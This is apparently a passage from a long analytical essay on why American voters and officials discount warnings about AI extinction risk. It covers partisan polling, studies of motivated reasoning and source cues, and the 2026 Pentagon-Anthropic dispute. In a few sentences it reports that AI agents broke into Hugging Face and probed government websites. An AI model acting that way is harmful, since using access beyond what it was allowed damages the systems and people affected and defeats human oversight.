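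Wording also affects how worried the country as a whole appears. In late May and early June, 27% of registered voters said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). At almost the same time, 22% of adults agreed with a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, shown without his name, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence (YouGov, 2026). In September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*). People can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely, so the higher September figure doesn't mean that fear nearly tripled over the summer.

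The timing of the Politico poll is also a problem, because its interviews began the day before Trump told Huang that the danger was a hoax and ended the day after. Some respondents would have heard him, but most probably hadn't. The poll therefore can't cleanly measure opinion before he spoke or test the effect of what he said.

Sampling error also makes a change in the gap hard to detect. If about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans answered the ABC question on extinction, the margin of error on the 16-point gap would be about 6 points, so the gap is real. But the margin on a *change* in the gap between two polls of that size would be about 9 points. Even if ABC had asked the identical question in August, it could easily have missed a 5-point fall among Republicans.

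### Questions that pollsters repeated

Pew Research Center has the best evidence on how views changed in each party, because it has asked Americans since 2021 whether they are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The table shows the share who were more concerned.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
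| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 (June) | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Republicans used to be more concerned than Democrats, but between 2023 and June 2026 their concern fell by 10 points while Democrats' rose by 10. This 20-point swing was complete before the administration's September campaign. The total for all adults barely moved, going from 52% to 51%, 50% and back to 52%, so a steady national figure can hide opposite shifts in the two parties. Two other repeated questions also showed little change overall. Quinnipiac University Poll found almost no change since March in the balance between people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and people who expect the opposite. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October found 62% afraid of losing control of AI, about the same as in August 2025. Both results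 are evidence against a collapse in public worry, but without figures for each party they can't rule out a split.

In Pew's polls, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties did not change significantly. This is consistent with people taking cues from politicians, because committed partisans are the most likely to notice those cues. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and backed rapid AI development, which could have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents long before anyone at the Defense Department posted about effective altruism. Annual polls can't confirm that explanation.

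Democrats also had reasons other than extinction to worry about AI. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share went from 70% to 68%. An AP poll reported by Common Dreams found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment in September 2026, up from about half in 2025. Fox News had already found in December 2025 that the share of liberals who were very or extremely worried about AI had risen by 13 points in two years, compared with 7 points for all voters.

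YouGov has asked more than once about extinction, which is closer to what effective altruists warn about. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

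By the formula above, the gap between liberals and conservatives changed by 19 − (−1), or 20 points, the same as the swing between the parties in Pew's polls. But here nearly all of the change came from liberals. Conservative Republicans became much less concerned about AI in daily life, yet conservatives were about as likely as before to fear that it would end humanity. This counts against the idea that attacks on the people warning about AI made conservatives stop believing the warnings, but does not refute it. The comparison covers three years, and the second measurement may have come too early to show the campaign's full effect. Conservatives' concern could also have risen during the summer's incidents and then fallen back.

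Changes in opinion that came before September could easily be blamed on Trump's remarks that month. For example, the share of Republicans who told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66% at the start of June to 56% in late July, seven weeks before he spoke. YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* reported 68% for a similar question in early May. A 10-point fall between two ordinary polls could be partly chance, but if it had happened between August and October, commentators would surely have said that Republicans were following Trump.

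### Did Republicans take Trump's word for it?

The October ABC poll allows a rough test because it covered several dangers. If Trump and the Defense Department had discredited the warnings of extinction in particular, the parties should have disagreed more about extinction than about other risks. The gap was 16 points on extinction, 13 on people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 30 on economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw as a high risk. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The wide gap on inequality is unsurprising because the issue has long divided the parties, but the comparison gives no sign that extinction had become an unusually partisan subject.

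Many Republicans also disagreed with Trump about what to do. In the same poll, 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Among Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement, 80% approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Loyal supporters may have been following his cue, or people who already agreed with him about technology may have been more likely to call themselves MAGA. The share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 41% to 35% in a year (Gallup, 2026). This was the largest fall in any political group, although Republicans remained the most trusting.

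The parties differed more clearly over what to do about AI. In the Politico poll, 58% of respondents on the left wanted to pause AI development, compared with 44% on the right, where another 40% wanted it to continue. In May, Fox News (2026) had found that six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating AI rules with other countries and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. AP-NORC found Republicans more likely than Democrats to think it important to compete with countries such as China, yet most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. A Republican can believe both that AI is dangerous and that a pause would hand the technology to a rival, so someone who looked only at opinions on a pause would overestimate how far the parties disagreed about the danger.

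Neither party had won most voters' trust on AI. Scripps News, carrying AP's report on the September poll, says that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. In the ABC poll, 26% of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI, 19% trusted Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. In April the two parties had been about level. Voters who don't see their own party as an authority on AI have less reason to believe what it says about the danger, which may partly explain why Republican worry did not fall sharply.

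None of the questions in the table of polls mentioned effective altruism. The polls measured what people thought of a claim, which can differ from what they would think if a particular person made it. In its late-spring poll, YouGov asked Americans about comments adapted from Pope Leo XIV without saying whose they were. People who disliked the pope agreed with the comments about as often as people who liked him. Similarly, a Republican who despises effective altruists could tell a pollster that AI might end humanity, but refuse to listen to an effective altruist who says the same thing.

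## Do officials discount these warnings too?

Elected officials and their advisers decide whether to slow AI development, so their reactions to a warning matter more than most people's. No published experiment appears to have tested how they respond to warnings about misalignment. But researchers have tested how politicians and judges handle unwelcome information, and the Trump administration's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 left a public record.

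### Politicians reading unwelcome figures

Danish city councils can run schools and maintain roads themselves or pay private companies to do it, and councillors disagree strongly about which is better. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) used this disagreement to test whether 954 councillors could read a simple table.

Some councillors saw how many parents were satisfied with two fictional schools, one public and one private. The first school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the second had 47 and 9. As in the skin-cream problem, comparing the raw counts gives the wrong answer, because 84% of parents were satisfied with the second school and only 77% with the first. The researchers varied which school was the public one. Other councillors saw the same numbers for "School A" and "School B".

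With the neutral labels, about three-quarters of councillors picked the right school, whatever they thought of privatisation. When the schools were labelled "public" and "private", councillors' views affected their answers. In that experiment and a parallel one on road maintenance, 84–98% answered correctly when the figures fully suited their views, and 38–61% did when the figures were most at odds with them.

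Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce the bias. They showed councillors the results of two rehabilitation providers for one, three or five kinds of injury, with the same provider ahead every time. When the private provider was ahead, the gap in success rates between councillors who most liked the answer and those who most disliked it grew from 28 to 50 percentage points. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the answer, whose success rate rose from 77% to 92%. When the public provider was ahead, the gap grew by a similar amount, but the increase was not statistically significant.

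The researchers argue that people who were merely weighing the figures against their earlier beliefs would not have behaved like this. That conclusion seems hasty, because people may recheck a result that surprises them, as with the handgun figures, and five rows give them more chances than one to catch a mistake. Loyalty to a side may still play a part, but it isn't needed to explain the pattern.

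*Motivated reasoning and policy information* (Christensen and Moynihan, 2020) tested whether people judge more fairly when they have to defend their answer. The study gave 889 councillors and 2,109 members of the public a similar problem about care for the elderly. Some also had to write an argument suitable for discussion with someone who disagreed. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers.

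| Participants | When the answer was least welcome | When it was most welcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no argument required | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Politicians, argument required | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Public, no argument required | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public, argument required | 47% | 81% | 34 |

Having to justify an answer made the politicians more biased and seems to have made the public less so. The reduction in the public's bias was only marginally significant, and not even that when the researchers included people who had failed an attention check. The difference between the two groups' reactions was more robust. In a separate experiment, politicians who had to justify their answer spent 21% longer reading the figures, so they were not careless.

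Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn on the job to treat a demand for reasons as a cue to defend their position, because voters punish them for changing their minds. The effect was clear among councillors with at least five years in office and absent among those elected the year before, but the two estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be chance. Both studies also surveyed councillors in the same weeks of 2014. Many councillors probably took part in both, so the findings do not confirm each other as well as findings from two separate samples would.

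A senator who has to explain her position on AI at a televised hearing may therefore read a test result less accurately than she would in her office. But the councillors looked at fictional numbers for less than a minute and had nothing at stake. The researchers never varied who supplied the figures, so their results show how councillors treat unwelcome evidence, but not how they treat distrusted messengers.

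Two members of the Danish team, Dahlmann and Petersen, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they write that evidence eventually changes politicians' attitudes because few can deny unambiguous evidence for years and stay credible. They present this as a belief rather than a finding, and this pressure would help less with a danger that produces no unambiguous evidence until late.

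### Judges who disagreed about risk but not about law

Professional training may offer some protection against identity-protective cognition. For *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem asked whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve had broken a law against dumping debris. In one version these people were helping immigrants, and in the other they were construction workers.

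Members of the public favoured the culprits they sympathised with. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% found that the immigrants' helpers had broken the law, but only 41% said the same of the construction workers. Egalitarian communitarians leaned the other way, at 52% and 74%. Across both problems, worldview changed the public's chance of finding a violation by an average of 22 percentage points (±6). The estimate was 12 points (±14) for students, 2 (±14) for lawyers and −5 (±12) for judges. The judges' results were 20 times more probable if judges had no bias than if they had a 10-point bias, but only about three times more probable than if they had a 5-point bias.

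However, the judges split along the same cultural lines as everyone else when asked how dangerous global warming and legalising marijuana were. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from identity-protective cognition only when they are reasoning about law. The two halves of the study are not quite comparable, because the legal problems were an experiment and the questions about risk were a survey. The judges may have disagreed about global warming because they trusted different scientists rather than because they misread evidence.

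If expertise protects people only within their own field, a specialist at a government testing institute may be able to judge fairly whether an AI model deceived its testers. A defence secretary or a senator has no such training and would have to decide whether to trust the specialist, whose connections could count against her as much as a charity director's would. AI testing may also be too new to have given its practitioners the shared habits that judges acquire over a career.

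### Disliking the remedy

Officials may also doubt a danger because they dislike the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that much scepticism about environmental science comes from dislike of the usual remedies, not of the problem itself. In one experiment, participants read a forecast that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed policy. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, only 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers. In another experiment, supporters of gun control were more inclined to play down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

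The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, so the Republican percentages probably come from a few dozen people, and the true difference could be much smaller than 33 points. Still, the result agrees with Kahan's earlier experiment, in which individualists believed climate findings more readily when the remedy was nuclear power.

Solution aversion can affect someone who trusts the messenger completely. If the admired general told a senator that AI development had to stop for two years, the senator might doubt the danger because he hated the idea of stopping. If the charity director, whom the senator distrusts, asked only for better security at AI laboratories, he might accept the remedy and still dismiss the director's account of the danger.

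An official can also oppose a slowdown without doubting the danger at all, because China might continue alone. Suppose she rates a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and a Chinese lead in AI as a loss of 10. With some invented probabilities, her choices look like this:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that China takes the lead | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 10% | 20% | 12 |
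| Only the United States slows down | 8% | 50% | 13 |
| Both countries slow down | 4% | 20% | 6 |

This official should vote against an American pause even though she thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. She should also be eager to negotiate with China. Solution aversion would instead lead her to lower her 10% estimate because she disliked a pause. When an official announces only that he opposes a pause, we can't tell whether he accepts the risk but objects to the policy, or has lowered his estimate of the risk because he dislikes the policy.

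### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, although the company's links to effective altruism were already public. Early in 2026, the two disagreed over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

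Hegseth complained that "sanctimonious rhetoric" from effective altruism was being used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Forlini quotes this alongside the administration's September attacks on the movement, but Hegseth said it during the February dispute, which was about who controls military software, not whether AI might cause human extinction. The department had worked willingly with Anthropic until the company refused its terms, so its interest in using Claude freely explains the dispute better than dislike of effective altruists does. Linking Anthropic to effective altruism may still have helped Hegseth present a contract dispute as disloyalty.

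Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits on surveillance and weapons. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had agreed to all lawful uses and relied largely on existing law to set the limits, so the terms may have mattered more than the company. If the terms had been identical, hostility to the messenger would be the natural explanation for why the department excluded Anthropic but reached an agreement with OpenAI.

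Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, has called the ideology of effective altruism "dangerous", according to Forlini. He may have reached that view by thinking about AI risk, but he had also spent months in a bitter dispute with a company he associated with the movement.

Curi and Caputo (2026) note in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that some in the administration had set such complaints aside before. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and senior White House officials met Dario Amodei less than two weeks later. The treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve also called in the heads of large banks to discuss the threat the model posed to their computer systems.

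The banks' meeting is strong evidence that officials did not ignore everything Anthropic told them, since they took its warning seriously only weeks after the administration had excluded the company. But this warning concerned a familiar danger, outside experts could check it, and the remedy was to repair software rather than to stop building AI. Officials also wanted the model for their own purposes. That interest and the milder remedy probably both contributed to their response.

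### Why the White House rejected a slowdown

Amodei's appeal of 12 September was far less welcome. Within two days, Trump had denied the danger and rejected the remedy. According to Asianet Newsable, he argued that the United States had to keep its lead over China and that the industry was already sufficiently regulated. David Sacks, by then no longer Trump's adviser, predicted that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused. He added that the fear was becoming a panic, which political actors had an incentive to encourage before an election. He also said that anyone who believed frontier AI would end humanity should not be running a company that builds it.

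Sacks's last point deserves an answer whatever his motives, because Amodei's actions are evidence of what Amodei believes. One answer is that someone who expects a catastrophe might still build AI if he thought others would build it less carefully. But that answer is also convenient for Amodei, and an official who finds it unconvincing isn't necessarily protecting his own group.

According to Forlini, the administration also resisted because officials feared that a slowdown would bring down the American stock market, which AI companies' shares had lifted. Officials did not announce this fear themselves, but if she is right, it would give them a motive to disbelieve the warnings.

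The argument about China is a serious objection to an American pause but not to a joint one. Forlini reports that Trump was also quick to reject an international slowdown. An official who thought China would cheat could reject a joint slowdown too, but she would have no reason to call the danger a hoax, as Trump did. Concern about China therefore explains his opposition to a slowdown better than his denial of the danger. Solution aversion could explain both, as could a sincere judgment that the technology is less dangerous than its makers claim.

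Hostility to effective altruists is a weaker explanation for the refusal, because people outside the movement were asking for the same thing. Curi and Caputo name Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. Musk had worked in Trump's administration, and Altman had clashed with directors who had EA ties. Their support made no visible difference. This evidence is inconclusive, though, because Trump's circle regarded Amodei as the chief spokesman for AI safety and may have seen the others as joining his campaign.

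### The memo

In the week of 21 September, a memo attacking effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, say that a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House wrote it with Trump in mind. The adviser portrayed the movement as a fringe, cultish group that puts "shrimp over families" and foreigners before citizens. He named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built its network, and called Anthropic's ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot". He also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly connect Amodei with any of them.

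These are almost entirely source cues, and they may be persuasive because the effective altruism movement does lean left. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of its members did. A conservative official could understand effective altruists correctly and still see them as political opponents.

The memo can't have caused Trump's refusal, because it reached the White House a week after he refused. It is good evidence of what one adviser thought would persuade Trump, but much weaker evidence of what actually persuaded him. Administration allies also had a reason to attack Amodei that didn't depend on distrusting him. Curi and Caputo's sources say that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil, with midterm elections approaching. Forlini thinks opponents of regulation attacked the movement to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to new laws. If she is right, they attacked the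 messenger because they already disliked the remedy.

A smaller incident, months earlier, had more to do with the messenger. Members of Anthropic's team asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and White House officials advised against it because, as one told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. A president who never meets a messenger misses whatever evidence he might have brought, as did the Trump supporters who stopped asking for *Nature*'s articles after the journal endorsed Biden. However, the account rests on one unnamed official, and "weird" could refer to Amodei's manner rather than any movement.

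### What officials did accept

On 29 September, five days after Curi and Caputo reported on the memo, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord with Trump at the White House. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire outside auditors and give a board committee responsibility for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The administration included Anthropic in the accord despite distrusting it. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face and probed government websites, plausibly explain why the administration acted at all, since a government would seem to have little reason to want auditors for a harmless technology. But the accord may also have been meant to calm voters and head off legislation before the midterms. Its terms are what solution aversion would predict, because they do not require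 anyone to slow down and they leave responsibility with the companies, where Sacks had said it belonged. Without records of what officials told one another, we can't tell whether they had become more worried or had only found a remedy they could accept.

Four days before the accord, the United States announced that it had agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks on AI. If fear of losing to China had been the only objection to a slowdown, we would expect negotiation (third row of the table of policies). The agreement fits that explanation, but it is a modest step, since two governments can warn each other about accidents while building AI as fast as they can. They may also have wanted something to announce at a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that was mainly about other matters.

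Some Republicans took up the warnings. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and a Democratic colleague, Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill that would require federal testing of advanced AI systems, including tests for loss of control. A year later, Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in can't have prompted the bill, which the senators had introduced ten months earlier.

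Hawley's record shows that a Republican can take the danger from AI seriously even when effective altruists are also warning about it. But he had wanted to restrain large technology companies for years, so these warnings came with a remedy he already favoured. He might have found them less convincing if the remedy had been to give those companies more money.

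## Does a warning fare better from another messenger?

A conservative who wouldn't listen to the charity director might listen to Hawley. Most of the evidence on changing the messenger comes from experiments done years ago with Republicans, about global warming.

### Republicans who accept climate science

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested whether a correction works better when it comes from a Republican. All 1,338 participants read an article in which the Republican senator James Inhofe called climate regulation alarmist and the science unsettled. One group read only the article. The other groups also read a correction from scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. Every version cited the same scientific reports and urged people to defer to the experts.

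Republican politicians were generally the most persuasive. *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports that a Republican's correction raised how seriously Republicans and independents took climate change by up to 15% more than a scientist's did. An earlier pilot study by the same two researchers shows the pattern in more detail, with these average answers from Republicans on a scale from 1 to 10.

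| Republicans' belief that | No correction | From scientists | From Democrats | From Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening | 6.39 | 7.20 | 6.51 | 7.61 |
| Human activity affects it | 5.45 | 5.59 | 5.49 | 6.23 |

Each average comes from only 46 to 64 people, and the corrections in the pilot differed in wording as well as in speaker. In the first row, the difference between Republican and Democratic politicians is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between Republican politicians and scientists could easily be. Only about a fifth of the participants in the main experiment were Republicans, so its estimates for them are also rough.

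Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested sympathetic messengers in a real advertising campaign, described in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021). According to The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, they randomly selected zip codes in two competitive congressional districts and showed people there online videos for a month in summer 2019. The speakers were a retired Air Force general, an evangelical Christian academic, a Republican former congressman and the Republican president of a think tank. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, half of whom had received the advertisements. The table shows the 540 Republicans' answers.

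| Republicans who said that global warming | Without the videos | With the videos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is real | 33% | 40% | 7 points |
| Is caused by humans | 19% | 29% | 10 points |
| Will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | 16 points |

If about half of these Republicans received the videos, the margin of error on each difference is roughly 8 points, so the first difference could be chance, but the last almost certainly isn't. These are large effects for advertisements that people saw about seven times among everything else online. However, Grist reported that the campaign targeted conservatives with middling views on climate change, who are easier to persuade than firm sceptics.

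The campaign also can't show how much the speakers mattered, because nobody saw the same videos with a Democratic senator in them. The general talked about rising seas at military bases, an argument that may persuade Republicans whoever makes it.

Neither study measured how long its effects lasted. Benegal and Scruggs asked people for their opinions right after they read the article, and Goldberg and colleagues surveyed people only once after the campaign. Another experiment, which surveyed the same people repeatedly, suggests such effects can fade quickly. In that experiment, accurate news coverage of climate science made people better informed at first, but the gains had largely disappeared by later surveys, and opinion pieces by sceptics reversed them.

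Some evidence also weighs against relying on political allies. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) compared several ways of correcting false beliefs about climate change, COVID-19 and vaccines. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus and were endorsed by the reader's own party worked no better than ordinary corrections. Readers found the same corrections less credible when the other party endorsed them, and there were signs that these could backfire. The experiments on vaccine endorsements during the pandemic were similarly discouraging. The evidence therefore supports removing a distrusted messenger somewhat more strongly than adding a trusted one.

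### Speaking against one's own interest

Shared identity can't fully explain why Republican politicians were persuasive in Benegal and Scruggs's experiment, because Democrats also agreed with climate science more when the correction came from a Republican than from a Democrat. The researchers suggest in The Monkey Cage that Republicans are persuasive on this subject because they rarely take such a position and may suffer politically for it. In 2010, Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary after calling for action on climate change. He was later one of the four speakers in Goldberg's videos.

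In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had participants read an argument about how much power prosecutors should have, supposedly from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, which would have helped him. When he argued for more, against his own interest, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

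The reliability model predicts this, because an unreliable speaker is unlikely to give a warning that costs him something.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken refined the explanation in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). They distinguished two reasons for doubting a speaker. He may say what his audience or employer wants to hear (reporting bias), or his background may have shown him only one side of the subject (knowledge bias). In their experiments, a politician's speech in favour of environmental protection was more persuasive when people had expected him to favour business.

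A personal sacrifice is good evidence against a reporting bias but much weaker evidence against a knowledge bias, because someone can give up a career for a belief he picked up from his colleagues.

### Do AI executives and their staff qualify?

AI executives who warn about their own products face some public distrust. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of five countries in which 42% of people thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. An executive's warning can seem to go against his own interest, like the criminal in Walster's study asking for stronger prosecutors, but this makes it persuasive only if the audience believes he stands to lose by it. A listener who accepts the charge that alarm is marketing will think Dario Amodei's warnings serve his own interest, as if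 the criminal were asking for weaker prosecutors.

Warning people about AI can hurt a company's business. Anthropic is preparing for a share sale that Curi and Caputo expect to be a record, and they report that the White House campaign against Amodei is worrying investors. They also write that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are trying to promote AI's benefits because of a growing public backlash. If frightening people were simply good for business, we would expect these executives to do it too. But the companies sell different things, and Anthropic gains more than Nvidia from a reputation for caution.

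Amodei still stood to gain a great deal from the technology he was warning about. In his September appeal, he asked for a slower pace across the industry, which is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down alone.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had less power than the executives and probably more to fear from them. Many were also asking for something that could reduce the value of their shares. But signing with about 1,300 colleagues is safer than protesting alone, and those at Anthropic were taking a position close to the one their chief executive announced six weeks later. A suspicious reader could also say that the signatories were protecting their jobs, because many of them do AI research and the letter asked the government to slow its automation. That motive seems too weak to explain the letter, since they could easily find other work, but it means the letter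 isn't a pure case of people speaking against their own interest.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September was a clearer sacrifice. Besides his salary, a departing researcher may give up shares, and he loses far more if he leaves before receiving them than if he has already sold them. But resigning doesn't remove a knowledge bias, because a researcher from Anthropic has spent his working days among people who worry about the same danger.

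A resignation can also be strong evidence that one person is sincere and weak evidence that he is right. Suppose the leading companies employ 10,000 people, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of resigning in public this year over fears of extinction, even if the danger is slight. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99%

With these invented numbers, we should expect about five such resignations whether or not the danger is serious, so hearing of one should hardly change anyone's mind. Fifty would be much harder to dismiss, unless the employees were copying one another. A departing employee can add information that outsiders don't have, such as an internal test result or a safety rule that managers ignored.

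Politicians already use insiders as messengers. In September, according to Common Dreams, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen argued for a slowdown by pointing out that the people building AI were worried about losing control of it. A listener can understand that argument without having heard of effective altruism.

### Sanders and Bannon on one platform

The Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington on 15 September, offered a different kind of messenger because its headliners, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, agree about very little.

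The coalition had already appeared in October 2025, when Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. Other signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement. One of its founders is Jaan Tallinn, the EA donor who led Anthropic's first funding round, so a critic who looks into the organisers can still find a link to effective altruism. That link is a reason to ask who wrote the statement, but it hardly suggests that Bannon signed it on behalf of effective altruists.

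The agreement between Sanders and Bannon is better evidence of how broad the opposition to AI companies is than of how likely extinction is. Agreement between opponents can be better evidence than agreement between friends, because opponents are less likely to share the same mistakes, but Sanders and Bannon both distrust the billionaires who run technology companies. At the Assembly, Sanders complained that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions about AI. Two people who share that distrust might support the same restrictions without having independently examined the evidence on misalignment.

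Bannon's position was surprising because he had worked for Trump, who had dismissed fears of AI as a hoax the day before. A Republican could take it as a sign that people on her side can worry about AI too. In the HPV experiment, unexpected advocates narrowed the gap between groups in a similar way, but no participant saw two opponents make the same argument together. A joint appearance could reassure each side that the subject isn't partisan, or each side could be put off by the other's advocate.

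A speaker can also undo the advantage with the rest of his speech. Van Hollen said that AI should not be a partisan issue, but he also accused Trump of giving technology investors a free hand in return for their support. Sanders blamed Congress under both parties, then called the president's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing". Both men may have been right, but a Republican listener would have heard the usual party cue along with the warning.

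The coalition may appeal most widely on practical questions. Common Dreams reported September polling in which about 60% of voters, regardless of party, supported limits on new data centres. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans favoured a pause in developing more advanced AI and 31% favoured continuing. People can support such measures for different reasons, including electricity bills, jobs or fear of extinction.

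### Has anyone tested this with AI?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people believe the same warning about misalignment more from one human messenger than from another. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment comes closest, but its messenger was a chatbot and its subject was economics.

Some evidence comes from a talk by Nate Soares, whom critics would connect with the movement. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In March 2026, he spoke about the book for 13 minutes at Harvard University. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

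*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or permanently and severely disempower humanity, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents were told to assume that companies would be largely free to develop AI without interference. Among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

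The event shows that a speaker from this part of the AI world can persuade a willing audience, at least for an evening. Distrustful people were unlikely to attend, so it can't show how they would react. The study had no control group, and 40 people who answered the first survey did not answer the second, perhaps because some had left unimpressed. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. Another speaker might have persuaded the same audience more or less than he did.

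Surveys have found that American women support regulating AI and pausing its development more than men do, although the best-known people warning about AI are mostly white men with technical backgrounds. Some people suspect that the warnings fail because these speakers are such a narrow group. If listeners only took a danger seriously when people like themselves described it, we might expect women to be less worried than men. The surveys make it doubtful that a lack of female messengers is a large obstacle, but they don't show that the speaker's identity has no effect, because women may have other reasons to worry.

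### Changing the message instead

Campaigners can also keep the same messenger and change the theme of the warning. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

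The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. If people picked a message as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 500 times, a simple score would be (1,200 − 500) / 3,500, or 0.2.

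Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The messages about children did well whatever their wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants, so people don't seem to reject every warning about mass death. They may find a familiar weapon easier to imagine than a machine with its own goals.

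Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The claim in the paper's abstract that it was the weakest theme "across all demographics" is therefore an overstatement.

The test is good evidence of which subjects people prefer, but it is often a poor guide to what persuades them. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Participants were also predicting their own reactions, and Cohen's students were badly wrong about what had influenced them. One unpopular message could lower a whole theme's score, as happened with mental health. People can also fully believe a message about extinction and still find it unappealing.

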